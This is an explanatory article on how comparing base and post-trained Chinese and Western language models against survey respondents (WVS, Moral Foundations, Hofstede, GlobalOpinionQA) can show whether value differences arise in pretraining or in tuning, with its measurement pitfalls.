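# Base and post-trained Chinese language models as a test of where value differences arise

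## What base and post-trained models are, and what comparing them can show

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers build such a model in two phases. During pretraining, it learns to predict a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus. The result is the base model. During post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. This assistant is the tuned model, which is the one most people use and often has "chat" or "instruct" in its name.

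Chinese and Western models sometimes answer questions about religion, authority or ambition differently, and sometimes similarly. Tests on finished models can't explain either result. In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) gave a 40-item values questionnaire to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and two American models, ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 2.0. All three rated concern for others highly. DeepSeek rated power and achievement lower than the American models, which fits the usual picture of a collectivist culture. But its written explanations tended towards "As an AI, I don't have personal goals", so the lower ratings could just as well come from a decision about how a chatbot should describe itself. Segerer left open whether training data or chatbot design produced the gap.

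Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and DeepSeek have both published base models alongside the post-trained ones. Researchers can therefore narrow down where a value difference arises by looking for it before and after assistant training.

### The training stages

Pretraining starts with text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers that make up the model) so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. No one labels opinions as right or wrong, but the developer chooses the languages, websites and filters, and those choices determine which opinions appear often. The resulting base model does not write in one consistent voice. Given a question about whether children should obey their parents, it may continue with a forum reply,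 a sermon or more questions. The developer can publish the weights at this point as a base checkpoint.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model is still trained to predict text, but now on a much smaller set of example conversations, and it learns to imitate the answers in them. It picks up the format and tone of an assistant, along with whatever views the answers contain. Most developers don't release this intermediate model, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, does so for its OLMo models.

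Preference tuning then makes some answers more likely than others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the second model and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. A related method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to one prompt and rewards those that score better than the rest. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, ran these methods in different orders, always with SFT first, because a model must learn to put an option number in the answer slot before the other methods can work. Values can therefore enter the released model through the example answers,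 the people who compared answers, and the rules those people followed.

### Which base models researchers can get

Alibaba has published base checkpoints for several sizes of Qwen3.5, including 2B, 9B and 35B-A3B (the numbers count parameters, or weights, in billions). The Qwen team describes the 35B-A3B base as a "pre-trained only model" for fine-tuning and research and advises against direct conversation with it. DeepSeek's V4 family, released in April 2026, includes base versions of two models. V4-Flash-Base has 284 billion parameters and V4-Pro-Base has 1.6 trillion.

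Access to the newest Chinese models is less certain. Alibaba kept the weights of its November flagship closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). In December it opened a smaller model of the same generation, but TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) mentions no base version. On 3 December, DeepSeek posted a policy that reaffirmed open weights as its general course. Under that policy, it would open the weights of a model at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous capability only if an analysis showed an ample safety margin. A day later the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

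Outside researchers can compare only some Western models with their bases. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to finished assistants, and Google does the same with Gemini. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emulate or Estimate?* that developers do not release the base versions of frontier models. Researchers therefore use families with published bases, chiefly Meta's Llama, the French company Mistral's models, Google's Gemma, and OLMo, whose makers also publish the training data. As a result, the "Western" models in these studies are rarely the ones most Westerners use. Size is also a problem, because Liu and colleagues and Grief-Albert and colleagues ran their main experiments on bases of 7 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than even the smaller DeepSeek V4.

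### The World Values Survey as a yardstick

Expressed values are the priorities that a model's answers show under a stated test, and the term implies nothing about inner conviction. To judge whether those answers resemble Chinese people's, Americans' or no particular country's, researchers need human answers to the same questions. Many use the World Values Survey (WVS), an international programme that has asked people in many countries about social, political, religious and moral matters over several rounds. The seventh and latest round ran from 2017 to 2022 and has more than 1,000 respondents per country, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). It also comes with questionnaires in many languages, which *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) gives as one reason for using it. Researchers can therefore give a model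 the Chinese wording without translating it themselves.

Two results "on the WVS" may still rest on different questions. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) uses 206 items, while *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses 101. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, use 242 and convert the answers into the ten basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as power, tradition and benevolence. For any one of the ten, the score is

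v = Σ_q w_q Σ_a P(a|q) φ(a)

Here P(a|q) is the probability that the model gives answer a to question q, and φ(a) is the number of points that answer earns. The weight w_q is +1 if the question counts towards the value, −1 if it counts against it and 0 if it is irrelevant. The advantage of using probabilities is that a model split evenly between two answers gets a score that reflects the split.

Another doubt, which predates language models, is whether surveys can compare values accurately across cultures at all. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) raises this problem. If Chinese and American respondents use a ten-point scale differently, some of the gap between their answers comes from how they use the scale, and a model that reproduces that part of the gap has learned their response style.

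### Getting answers out of a base model

A tuned model will answer a survey question when asked. A base model may not, and researchers have three main ways round this.

One method is to give the model the question with its options and read off the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and so on. This takes little compute and works on any model with open weights, but it can give badly wrong results because a model may favour an option for its position in the list rather than its content. If "strongly agree" comes first on a question about the importance of religion, a base model that favours the first option will look religious, but reversing the options will make it look secular. Researchers can shuffle the options and average the results, which removes this bias but may leave only nearly equal probabilities for every option. Grief-Albert and colleagues saw signs of the bias in Qwen3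 at 14 billion parameters and chose another method for their main tests. Liu and colleagues did not score their base models at all before post-training.

Another method is the few-shot prompt, which places some solved examples before the question so that the base model continues the pattern. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) gives three examples to models without instruction tuning. The answers given in the examples in a prompt can bias the model's answer.

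The third method is plain text completion. Grief-Albert and colleagues wrote the opening of an interview, with the interviewer's question and an empty line for the participant, and had the base model fill in the line a hundred times per question. Another language model then matched each reply to a survey option. Between 79% and 87% of replies were usable, depending on the base model, and the discarded replies may differ from the ones kept. The matching model agreed with a human annotator on 74% of 200 sampled cases, which is decent but leaves room for error.

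With any of these methods, an effect of the prompt's format can be mistaken for a difference in values. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the answers of Qwen3-14B and its base model with Americans' answers to 59 economics questions. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and the public's answer shares, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. When the models answered as individual participants, the base model had an error of 0.263 and the tuned model 0.458. When they estimated the percentages directly, the base model had an error of 0.236 and the tuned model 0.213. Tuning increased the error in the first test but slightly reduced it in the second, so a researcher's conclusion about tuning would depend on which test they ran.

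*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) varied the wording of value prompts and found that this mostly changed how strongly models expressed a value, and seldom the direction. This is only partly reassuring, because a gap between two models is itself a difference in strength. Larger changes of format have more effect. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) moved ten tuned models from an abstract questionnaire to concrete dilemmas in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, the relative priority of tradition rose in all ten.

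The problem is worst when format and training stage change together. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* wraps questions to tuned models in the chat template, the markers that separate user from assistant, and gives text-completion models plain text. This is sensible, but any difference between a base model and its tuned version then combines the effects of tuning and the template. The error cancels in a comparison of Chinese and Western models only if the format affects both base models equally, which it may not. Alibaba trained the chat markers into its Qwen3.5-35B-A3B base to make later tuning more efficient, and a Western base without that preparation could respond quite differently to the same prompt. The safest design is to run all the models in several shared formats and rely only on the gaps that appear in every format.

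### The stage comparison

Write v(b,t) for the values expressed by base b after tuning t, with t = 0 for no tuning. C is a Chinese base and W a Western one, and tC and tW are the tunings their own developers gave them. Then

base gap = v(C,0) − v(W,0)

tuned gap = v(C,tC) − v(W,tW)

The tuned gap minus the base gap is what the two tunings changed between them. Rearranged, it equals the shift from tuning on the Chinese side minus the shift on the Western side:

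[v(C,tC) − v(C,0)] − [v(W,tW) − v(W,0)]

In an invented example, a Chinese base model scores 58 on a scale from 0 to 100 for the importance of tradition, and a Western base model scores 50. After tuning, they score 49 and 35. Tuning made both models less traditional, but it lowered the Chinese score by 9 points and the Western score by 15, so the gap between them grew from 8 points to 14. Someone who saw only the tuned models might wrongly suppose that the Chinese developer had trained its model to respect tradition.

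A gap of similar size between the base models and between their post-trained versions suggests that the difference arose before post-training. The most obvious possible cause is the pretraining corpora, which may differ in their mix of languages or in how they were filtered. But the base models also differ in size and architecture, and pretraining data can already contain assistant-style text.

If the gap appears only after tuning, that suggests the example answers or the preference data caused it. This conclusion depends most on a good base measurement. If two base models both choose option A nearly every time, they will show no gap regardless of what they learned from their corpora, and any difference after tuning will seem to come from tuning.

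Tuning can also remove a gap that existed between the base models. This could mean that the pretraining corpora differed but post-training gave the models a shared bias, perhaps because the developers have similar ideas of a polite assistant, or because one developer trained its model on the outputs of another's (distillation). Alternatively, both tuned models may have learned to decline the question in the same words.

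If the models show no gap before or after post-training, their corpora may overlap heavily, or the test may not be sensitive enough to detect a difference. Models that agree with each other may also still differ from people. Suppose, again with invented figures, that both post-trained models score 35, while Chinese respondents average 60 and Americans 50. Both models are then 25 points below the Chinese average and 15 below the American one. Detecting a bias that the models share therefore requires comparing them with human respondents as well as with each other.

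All four readings need more than one pair of models. Developers in the same country also differ from each other, so there is little reason to attribute a gap between Chinese and Western models to the country unless it is larger than the gap between, say, Qwen and DeepSeek. Adding survey questions doesn't help, because hundreds of answers from one Qwen model still reflect one developer's choices.

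### Why the crossed models matter

It is tempting to read the example as "8 points from the corpora and 6 from the tunings". That is correct only if each tuning would shift either base by the same amount. The four measured scores can't settle this. Two more can: v(C,tW), the Chinese base with the Western tuning, and v(W,tC), the Western base with the Chinese one. With them the tuned gap splits into a part that follows the base and a part that follows the tuning:

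v(C,tC) − v(W,tW) = [v(C,tC) − v(W,tC)] + [v(W,tC) − v(W,tW)]

Each row below is compatible with the same four invented scores of 58, 50, 49 and 35.

| v(C,tW) | v(W,tC) | Points that follow the base | Points that follow the tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 41 | 8 | 6 |
| 49 | 35 | 14 | 0 |
| 35 | 49 | 0 | 14 |

In the top row, each tuning lowers both bases by the same amount, so the simple reading holds. In the middle row, either tuning takes the Chinese base to 49 and the Western base to 35, so the whole gap between the finished models comes from the bases. In the bottom row, tuning overwrites whatever the base had, so the whole gap comes from the tuning. Without the crossed models, a stage comparison would show a base gap of 8 and a tuned gap of 14 in all three rows.

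The effect of tuning could realistically depend on the model's starting point. When Liu and colleagues gave versions of Llama 3.1 with different political leanings the same evenly mixed data, DPO left each version close to where it began, while a further round of SFT brought them all near the middle. Real crossed models exist because anyone with the hardware can tune published weights. The split between pretraining and tuning may also depend on whether it is calculated using v(C,tW) or v(W,tC). The two results differ whenever the two tunings differ more on one base than on the other. A single percentage for "the share due to pretraining" would then hide this difference, so a study would do better to report both figures.

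## Twenty finished Chinese and American models compared with survey respondents

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American tuned models and found that both groups answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. This was true even though China requires developers to build "socialist core values" into their models, while American companies decide for themselves what counts as harm. By contrast, in an earlier comparison of four models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini gave individualist answers and the Chinese models ChatGLM-2 and Ernie gave collectivist ones. But that study's only human sample was 30 Chinese university students, too narrow a group to show which public the models resembled.

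### How the comparison worked

The Chinese set had two versions each of Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, plus Ernie, GLM, Yi and Baichuan. The American set had three GPT, three Claude, two Gemini and two Llama models.

Every model answered two questionnaires. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 has 36 statements, and respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each one describes them. The statements cover care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. From the WVS, Haslett and colleagues took 19 items on which respondents rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable an action is, such as divorce, abortion, euthanasia or terrorism. These items share one scale, and Chinese respondents had answered all of them, which is not true of the survey's questions on political regimes.

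Haslett and colleagues had the models answer in English and in Chinese. In each language, they told the models they were Chinese, told them they were American, or didn't mention nationality. They ran each of these six combinations 20 times and averaged the answers. They compared the models with 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents on the moral questionnaire, and with 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents on the WVS.

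Some people give high ratings to everything. To remove this habit, the researchers turned each person's and each model's ratings into z-scores, which means subtracting the respondent's own average and dividing by the respondent's own standard deviation. They then computed the cosine similarity between a model's z-scores m and a person's z-scores h:

similarity = Σ_i m_i h_i / (√Σ_i m_i² × √Σ_i h_i²)

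The sum runs over the questionnaire's items. A value of 1 means the same pattern of high and low ratings, 0 means no relation and −1 means the opposite pattern. With z-scores, this value is the correlation between the two sets of answers. It reflects which actions a respondent finds more acceptable than others, but not how permissive the respondent is overall. A model that rated all 19 actions far more justifiable than either public does could still score highly.

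### What the coefficients mean

The main analysis used no personas and compared each public with the models' answers in that public's language. For the WVS, the fitted equation was

similarity = a − 0.30 N + b O + 0.03 (N × O)

N is +0.5 for a Chinese respondent and −0.5 for an American one, and O is coded the same way for the model's country. The −0.30 means that, averaged over the two groups of models, similarity to a Chinese respondent was 0.30 lower than similarity to an American. The 0.03 is the difference in that gap between Chinese and American models. The gap was about 0.315 for American models and about 0.285 for Chinese ones, so both groups were closer to Americans, and the difference between them was a tenth of the average gap.

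On the moral questionnaire, the same interaction was not significantly different from zero (p > 0.7). Models from both countries were again closer to the American respondents, by roughly 0.18.

Prompt language and persona affected the models' similarity to survey respondents more than the models' origin did. On the WVS, similarity was 0.042 higher when the prompt language matched the respondent's nationality and 0.038 higher when the persona did. Switching either to Chinese raises similarity to Chinese respondents and lowers similarity to American ones, so the gap between them changes by twice as much. Going from an English survey with an American persona to a Chinese survey with a Chinese persona narrows the gap by about 0.16, roughly half of the 0.30 lean towards Americans. Haslett and colleagues call the lean "only slightly mitigated", which perhaps understates the change, but the models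 still leaned towards Americans. On the WVS, personas moved models slightly more towards the other country's public than towards their own.

### How far the result reaches

The main WVS analysis excludes Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Ernie 4.5 and DeepSeek-V2 because they refused some items, such as the one on abortion, in all 20 runs. That left eight Chinese and seven American models. More models answered when given a persona, and the researchers then had to drop only DeepSeek-V2, GPT-4 and Yi-34B. The same items drove the result in this larger set, which is reassuring, but models tend to refuse on the contested subjects where publics differ most. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten survey questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused the ones on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts.

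The small WVS interaction was statistically significant, but this is easy to overinterpret because the regression's roughly 77,000 pairs of respondents and models included only 15 models. Surveying more people wouldn't make those 15 a better sample of Chinese and American AI.

A few subjects account for much of the lean. On the moral questionnaire, Americans and the models rated care above every other dimension, while Chinese respondents gave it average ratings. Leaving out the care items shrank the gap by about a third. The WVS items that mattered most were homosexuality, corporal punishment, casual sex and claiming government benefits without entitlement. Chinese respondents found homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans did, and corporal punishment and claiming such benefits more justifiable. Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality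 than American ones.

The moral questionnaire is also an unreliable measure here. Haslett and colleagues found that the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. Part of the models' lean toward Americans may therefore come from the questionnaire and how the two samples answered it, although all 20 models leaned further than the Chinese average did. The WVS result is more reliable because the Chinese average on that survey was closer to Chinese people, as it should be. But the comparison used only 19 of the survey's 290 items, leaving out work, government and Chinese politics, a subject on which Chinese models often refuse to answer questions.

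Models that are closer to Americans than to Chinese people can still differ considerably from Americans. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had models from DeepSeek and five American developers rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour, and compared their ratings with those of a national sample of Americans. Most models judged unfairness and cruelty more harshly than Americans did, and disloyalty and disobedience less harshly. Each developer's more capable models were further from the American public. Some preferences shared by Chinese and American models don't look especially American. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance*, report that models from both countries put the community before the individual in moral dilemmas.

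### Differences between developers

Other tests show larger differences, though these are often clearer between developers than between countries. Two studies used Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's framework, which scores national cultures on six dimensions, including acceptance of unequal power, individualism and indulgence.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave two DeepSeek models and four GPT models Hofstede's 24-question survey, reworded to ask partly about "the average person". They added up the differences between each model's six scores and a country's, and counted a total of 90 or less as strong alignment.

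| Model | Prompt | Distance to US | Distance to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | English | 68.5 | 298.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chinese | 119.5 | 233.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chinese, Chinese persona | 63.25 | 243.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | English | 155 | 240 |
| GPT-4.1 | Chinese | 182.75 | 89.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | Chinese, Chinese persona | 175.75 | 93.25 |

DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the United States when it answered in Chinese as a Chinese person. DeepSeek-V3.1 was also closer to the United States than to China under every prompt. Only GPT-4.1, an American model, strongly matched China. The exact distances deserve some caution because Hofstede's formulas include a constant for each dimension, and Luther and Brown set the constants so that their own results would run from 0 to 100. Testing other models could have changed the constants and therefore the distances to both countries.

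Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict that of Haslett and colleagues. They collected 281 claims from the debate website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 whether they agreed. Each answer counted towards one end of a Hofstede dimension. On all six dimensions, the two American models, taken together, differed from the two Chinese models in the same direction as the American public differs from the Chinese public.

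This comparison used only the statements on which the two groups had answered differently. If the groups had agreed on 90 of 100 statements, the result would be based on the other ten. The comparison can therefore show the direction of the groups' differences, but not how large the difference is overall.

When Negru and colleagues used all the statements, the national pattern was much less clear. They judged that Qwen matched Chinese culture on every dimension, while DeepSeek often did not. On acceptance of unequal power, where China scores high, the models could score from −2 to +2. Qwen scored −0.04 and DeepSeek −0.43 in Chinese, and GPT scored −0.10 and Llama −0.52 in English. The two Chinese models were 0.39 apart and the two American models 0.42, yet the averages for the two countries differed by less than 0.08. DeepSeek also scored highest of the four on indulgence, although Chinese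 culture scores low on it. With two models per country, it's hard to call any of these differences national.

Qwen's results in the two studies are compatible, because whether its answers look Chinese depends a good deal on the subject. A model's answers can be more tolerant of workplace hierarchy than those of its American rivals and still match American respondents' views on homosexuality and corporal punishment.

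The Economist found a similar mixture when it gave 25 models the WVS for a briefing in June 2026. It placed them on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and one from survival (a focus on basic collective needs) to self-expression. According to the investor Tunguz's summary in *AI Worldviews* (2026), most models fell in the self-expression half but were far apart within it. Qwen 3.6 Flash was next to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. DeepSeek's R1 was almost at the same point as OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the company's V4 Flash was at the opposite end of the traditional–secular axis from R1.

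A model's position on such maps can depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. Nguyen and Ahmad built a map from their ten questions, and all ten models that answered enough of them to get a position fell in the self-expression half, including the Chinese models Yi and Qwen2.5, the latter in three sizes. But changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the variation from rewording and random sampling was larger than the spread between models. That spread is also small when models agree, so this doesn't make the shared lean towards self-expression an artefact. Some distances between models are also more than noise. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was less than one unit from GPT-4o but nearly five from the 3-billion version, which hardly moved when the tone changed. All the prompts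 were in English, so the Chinese models might have different positions if prompted in Chinese.

### Why finished models cannot identify the stage

These studies measured the difference between Chinese and American models only after post-training. That difference is small on the questions Haslett and colleagues asked, which could mean that the base models already gave similar answers or that post-training removed a difference between them.

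Haslett and colleagues speculate about several causes. About half of the text on the web is in English, so pretraining may teach models the values of English speakers. If so, a Chinese base model should already lean towards American values. Efforts to make assistants harmless may also explain the high care ratings, since harmlessness is close to the questionnaire's idea of care. In that case, the high ratings should appear, or at least grow, during post-training. The researchers also mention OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of GPT models. Such outputs can be used as post-training examples or enter the pretraining corpus as ordinary text, so distillation could produce the lean towards American values at either stage.

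Negru and colleagues think tuning is the more likely source of the national differences they report, because developers are unlikely to have deliberately manipulated a corpus as large as the web. But corpora can also differ because of ordinary choices about languages and filters. Kirgis found that models cluster by developer and considers this consistent with an effect of tuning, but says the study can't identify the cause.

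Tunguz attributes the gap between DeepSeek R1 and V4 Flash to different post-training choices, but the two models also have different base models, so the gap could also come from pretraining. The effect of prompt language is ambiguous too, since Chinese models see Chinese text in both pretraining and post-training.

Researchers could give the same 19 WVS items to the published base versions of Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. Of the American models, they could test only the Llama models this way, because the base versions of the other eight are unpublished.

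## How preference tuning changed agreement with national opinions in early open models

In 2023 and 2024, most studies of whose opinions language models express tested only finished chatbots. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) also tested the base models and, where available, the versions in between. After tuning, the models' agreement with Americans rose relative to their agreement with people in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Perhaps turning any base model into an assistant pulls its answers towards American opinion, which would explain why finished Chinese models lean American. The results support part of that explanation, but they fit others about equally well.

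### Nine models and 245 questions

Ryan and colleagues started from two Western base models of 7 billion parameters and followed four routes from them to a chatbot.

| Base model | After SFT | After preference tuning | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | not released | Llama 2 Chat | people |
| Llama 2 | Tülu 2 | Tülu 2 DPO | GPT-4 |
| Mistral v0.1 | Mistral SFT | Zephyr | GPT-4 |
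| Mistral v0.1 | OpenChat 3.5 | Starling | GPT-4 |

None of these nine models is Chinese, but in an appendix Ryan and colleagues repeated the test on two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B and 01.AI's Yi-6B, and their chat versions.

The questions came from GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic built for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the WVS, along with the answers of each country's respondents. Pollsters asked most of the questions in only a few countries, so Ryan and colleagues chose one well-covered country from each of seven regions and kept the 245 questions asked in all seven countries (the United States, China, Jordan, Nigeria, Brazil, Germany and Australia).

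Ryan and colleagues took each model's answers from the probabilities it gave to the option letters. They gave base and tuned models the same prompt, which avoids the common problem of prompting the two differently. However, the prompt was laid out as a dialogue, which suits an assistant better than a base model.

### The measure on one question

One question asks whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The American and Chinese shares below are real, but the two models are invented.

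| Answer | Americans | Chinese | Invented base model | Invented tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Morally unacceptable | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Not a moral issue | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Depends on the situation | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Let P(a) be the model's share for answer a, C(a) the country's share, and M(a) the average of the two. Then

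similarity = 1 − ½ Σ_a P(a) log₂(P(a)/M(a)) − ½ Σ_a C(a) log₂(C(a)/M(a))

The two sums together make up the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Durmus and colleagues subtract the square root of the divergence rather than the divergence itself, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable. Ryan and colleagues averaged each model's similarity to each public over all the questions, then subtracted its similarity to another public from its similarity to Americans, a difference referred to here as the American lead.

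The invented base model has a similarity of 0.90 to Americans and 0.92 to Chinese respondents, so its American lead is about −2 points. The tuned model scores 0.89 and 0.79, a lead of about 10 points, even though it is slightly less similar to Americans than the base model. Tuning removed most of the model's "unacceptable" answers about alcohol, which lowered its similarity to Chinese respondents far more than to Americans. A large share of its answers is still "depends on the situation", which few people in either country chose.

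### What changed after tuning

For Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, the American lead over the three non-Western publics changed as follows, in percentage points.

| American lead over | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 | +4.2 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 | +1.7 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 | +6.0 |

The other models showed similar trends. All of them were closer to Nigerians than to Americans before tuning and closer to Americans afterwards.

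China had the smallest shift of the three countries. Nearly half of the United States' lead over China in agreement with Llama 2 Chat was already present in the base model, while almost all of its lead over Jordan appeared after tuning. The share of the American lean that comes from tuning therefore depends on the comparison country, even within a single pair of models.

The lead over Germany and Australia did not change significantly, and Brazil showed no clear shift either. This fits poorly with the idea that tuning made the models American, because a model that had picked up specifically American views should also have moved away from German opinion. The models seem instead to have moved towards answers that several mostly Western publics share, or at least reject less often.

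### Is "American" the right word?

Finished models do something similar to the invented example. Durmus and colleagues asked an Anthropic assistant about sex between unmarried adults. It gave 67.3% of its probability to "depends on the situation" and 0.8% to "morally unacceptable", which about 31% of Americans chose. This caution isn't an American opinion, but it will differ more from public opinion in countries where most people condemn the behaviour than from opinion in the United States. An assistant that has learned not to condemn people could therefore match American answers more closely than answers from those countries on many moral questions, without learning anything about Americans.

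Models may also agree more with the United States because its answers are closer to the middle of world opinion. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* compared how well DeepSeek-R1 agreed with each country to how well the average of all countries' answers agreed with that country. For the United States the two were about equal. China's answers were among the least like those of other countries. So a model that drifts towards the global average will probably come to agree more with the United States than with China, and the Llama figures are consistent with either this drift or a move towards Americans in particular.

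### How much a base model's answers mean

The measured change after tuning is unreliable if the measurement before tuning is unreliable. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models without instruction tuning spread their answers more evenly as they grew larger. The larger ones often gave every option nearly the same probability, regardless of the question or how Americans had answered it.

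A model like that still gets a similarity score for every country, and it will look most like whichever public is most evenly divided. The invented base model looked slightly Chinese for this reason, since Chinese respondents were more divided about alcohol than Americans were. The same effect could explain the early closeness to Nigeria, but checking this would require the base models' actual answer shares. Tuning then makes answers less even. Durmus and colleagues note that models trained with RLHF concentrate their probability on fewer options than pretrained models do, and this alone can change the ranking of countries.

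Option order is another possible source of error. Durmus and colleagues shuffled the options and got largely the same results, but they tested a post-trained assistant. Ryan and colleagues describe no such check for their base models, where option order is more likely to matter.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports that Rozado found chatbots lean left on political tests while their base models are comparatively neutral, and concluded that the preferences form during fine-tuning. That conclusion may be correct, but a model that answers such a test at random will also score near the centre, so neutrality is again weak evidence about what a base model has learned.

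Better answers after training can also mean that a model has learned the answer format. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) trained both the base and the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B on WVS data. Both often gave invalid answers on cultural tasks before this training, and much less often afterwards. The base model improved at the tasks while the instruct model got worse, which suggests that much of the base model's gain came from following instructions rather than from understanding cultures better.

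### A contrasting result from everyday dilemmas

Another 2024 comparison, *DailyDilemmas* by Chiu, Jiang and Choi, found hardly any cultural change after tuning. It used 1,360 everyday dilemmas written by GPT-4, such as whether to eat a dish you dislike that a friend cooked. Each dilemma offers two actions, and each action serves certain values, such as honesty or care. A model scores positively on a value if it tends to choose actions that serve that value and negatively if it tends to reject them. Chiu and colleagues grouped the values by several theories, including the two axes of the WVS cultural map.

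The base version of Llama-3-70B had a preference of 3.64% for traditional values, and the instruct version had 0.08%. Preferences for secular, survival and self-expression values barely changed. Preferences for emotions changed more, with the instruct version favouring joy, anticipation and optimism more than the base did, and sadness less. Chiu and colleagues suggest that emotional preferences shifted because human raters like upbeat, empathetic answers, and that cultural preferences changed little because pretraining and post-training data both come mostly from Western sources.

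This contradicts Ryan and colleagues less directly than it might seem to, because the dilemmas have no human answers to compare with and so can't show whether Llama 3 moved closer to Americans than to Chinese people. The one visible change, a weaker preference for tradition, is also the sort that would raise the model's agreement with Americans relative to Jordanians or Nigerians on moral questions. But if tuning had overhauled the model's cultural values, some trace should have appeared on the self-expression axis, where Western countries score high.

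The comparison is weak because it rests on one pair of models, and the two versions had different prompts. The base version needed worked examples before it would choose an answer. Chiu and colleagues tried at least 20 prompts on each base model, but the base version of Llama-2-70B still picked the first action in all 30 dilemmas, and the base version of Mixtral, a larger Mistral model, repeated the question. Ryan and colleagues' base models were much smaller ones from the same two developers. Reading answers from letter probabilities always produces a number, but that number may hide the same failure to choose between the options.

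### Whose preferences went into the tuning?

If American raters caused the shift, it should be strongest in models trained on feedback from Americans. But only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences, and Meta has not published that data. GPT-4 ranked the answers used to train the other three chatbots, so American raters could have influenced them only through GPT-4's own training. In that case, the shift would be a shared bias copied from GPT-4's judgements.

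In the most direct test of American feedback, Durmus and colleagues checked whether more RLHF changed whose opinions the Anthropic model resembled. Most of the people who gave feedback on the model were North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. To their surprise, the researchers found no strong effect, which they mention in a footnote without figures. The model's training also included written principles that encouraged it to consider non-American perspectives, which may have offset some of the raters' influence.

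Ryan and colleagues also examined the Starling reward model, which scores answers during preference tuning. They had it rate each of 181 countries as an answer to 554 Reddit questions, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking closely matched Americans' views in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.926 over the countries the poll covered. But the chatbot trained with this reward model didn't adopt its ranking, and had preferences similar to those of the other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues infer that a model keeps its base model's preferences on subjects that preference tuning never covers. The finding shows that a model need not adopt the American tastes in its reward signal, but it doesn't overturn the survey result, because the questions concern opinions about countries, not the opinions that people in those countries hold.

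It's also unclear that preference tuning causes the shift. Meta never released the SFT version of Llama 2 Chat, so the changes in the table above combine the effects of SFT and RLHF. And one of the Chinese chatbots shifted without any preference tuning.

### Chinese developers and later models

01.AI made Yi-6B-Chat with SFT only. After tuning, the model's agreement with opinions in Jordan, China and Nigeria fell relative to its agreement with opinions in the United States. Alibaba tuned Qwen1.5-7B-Chat with RLHF, and that model's relative agreement stayed about the same or moved in the same direction. Neither result suggests that a Chinese developer's tuning brings a model closer to Chinese public opinion.

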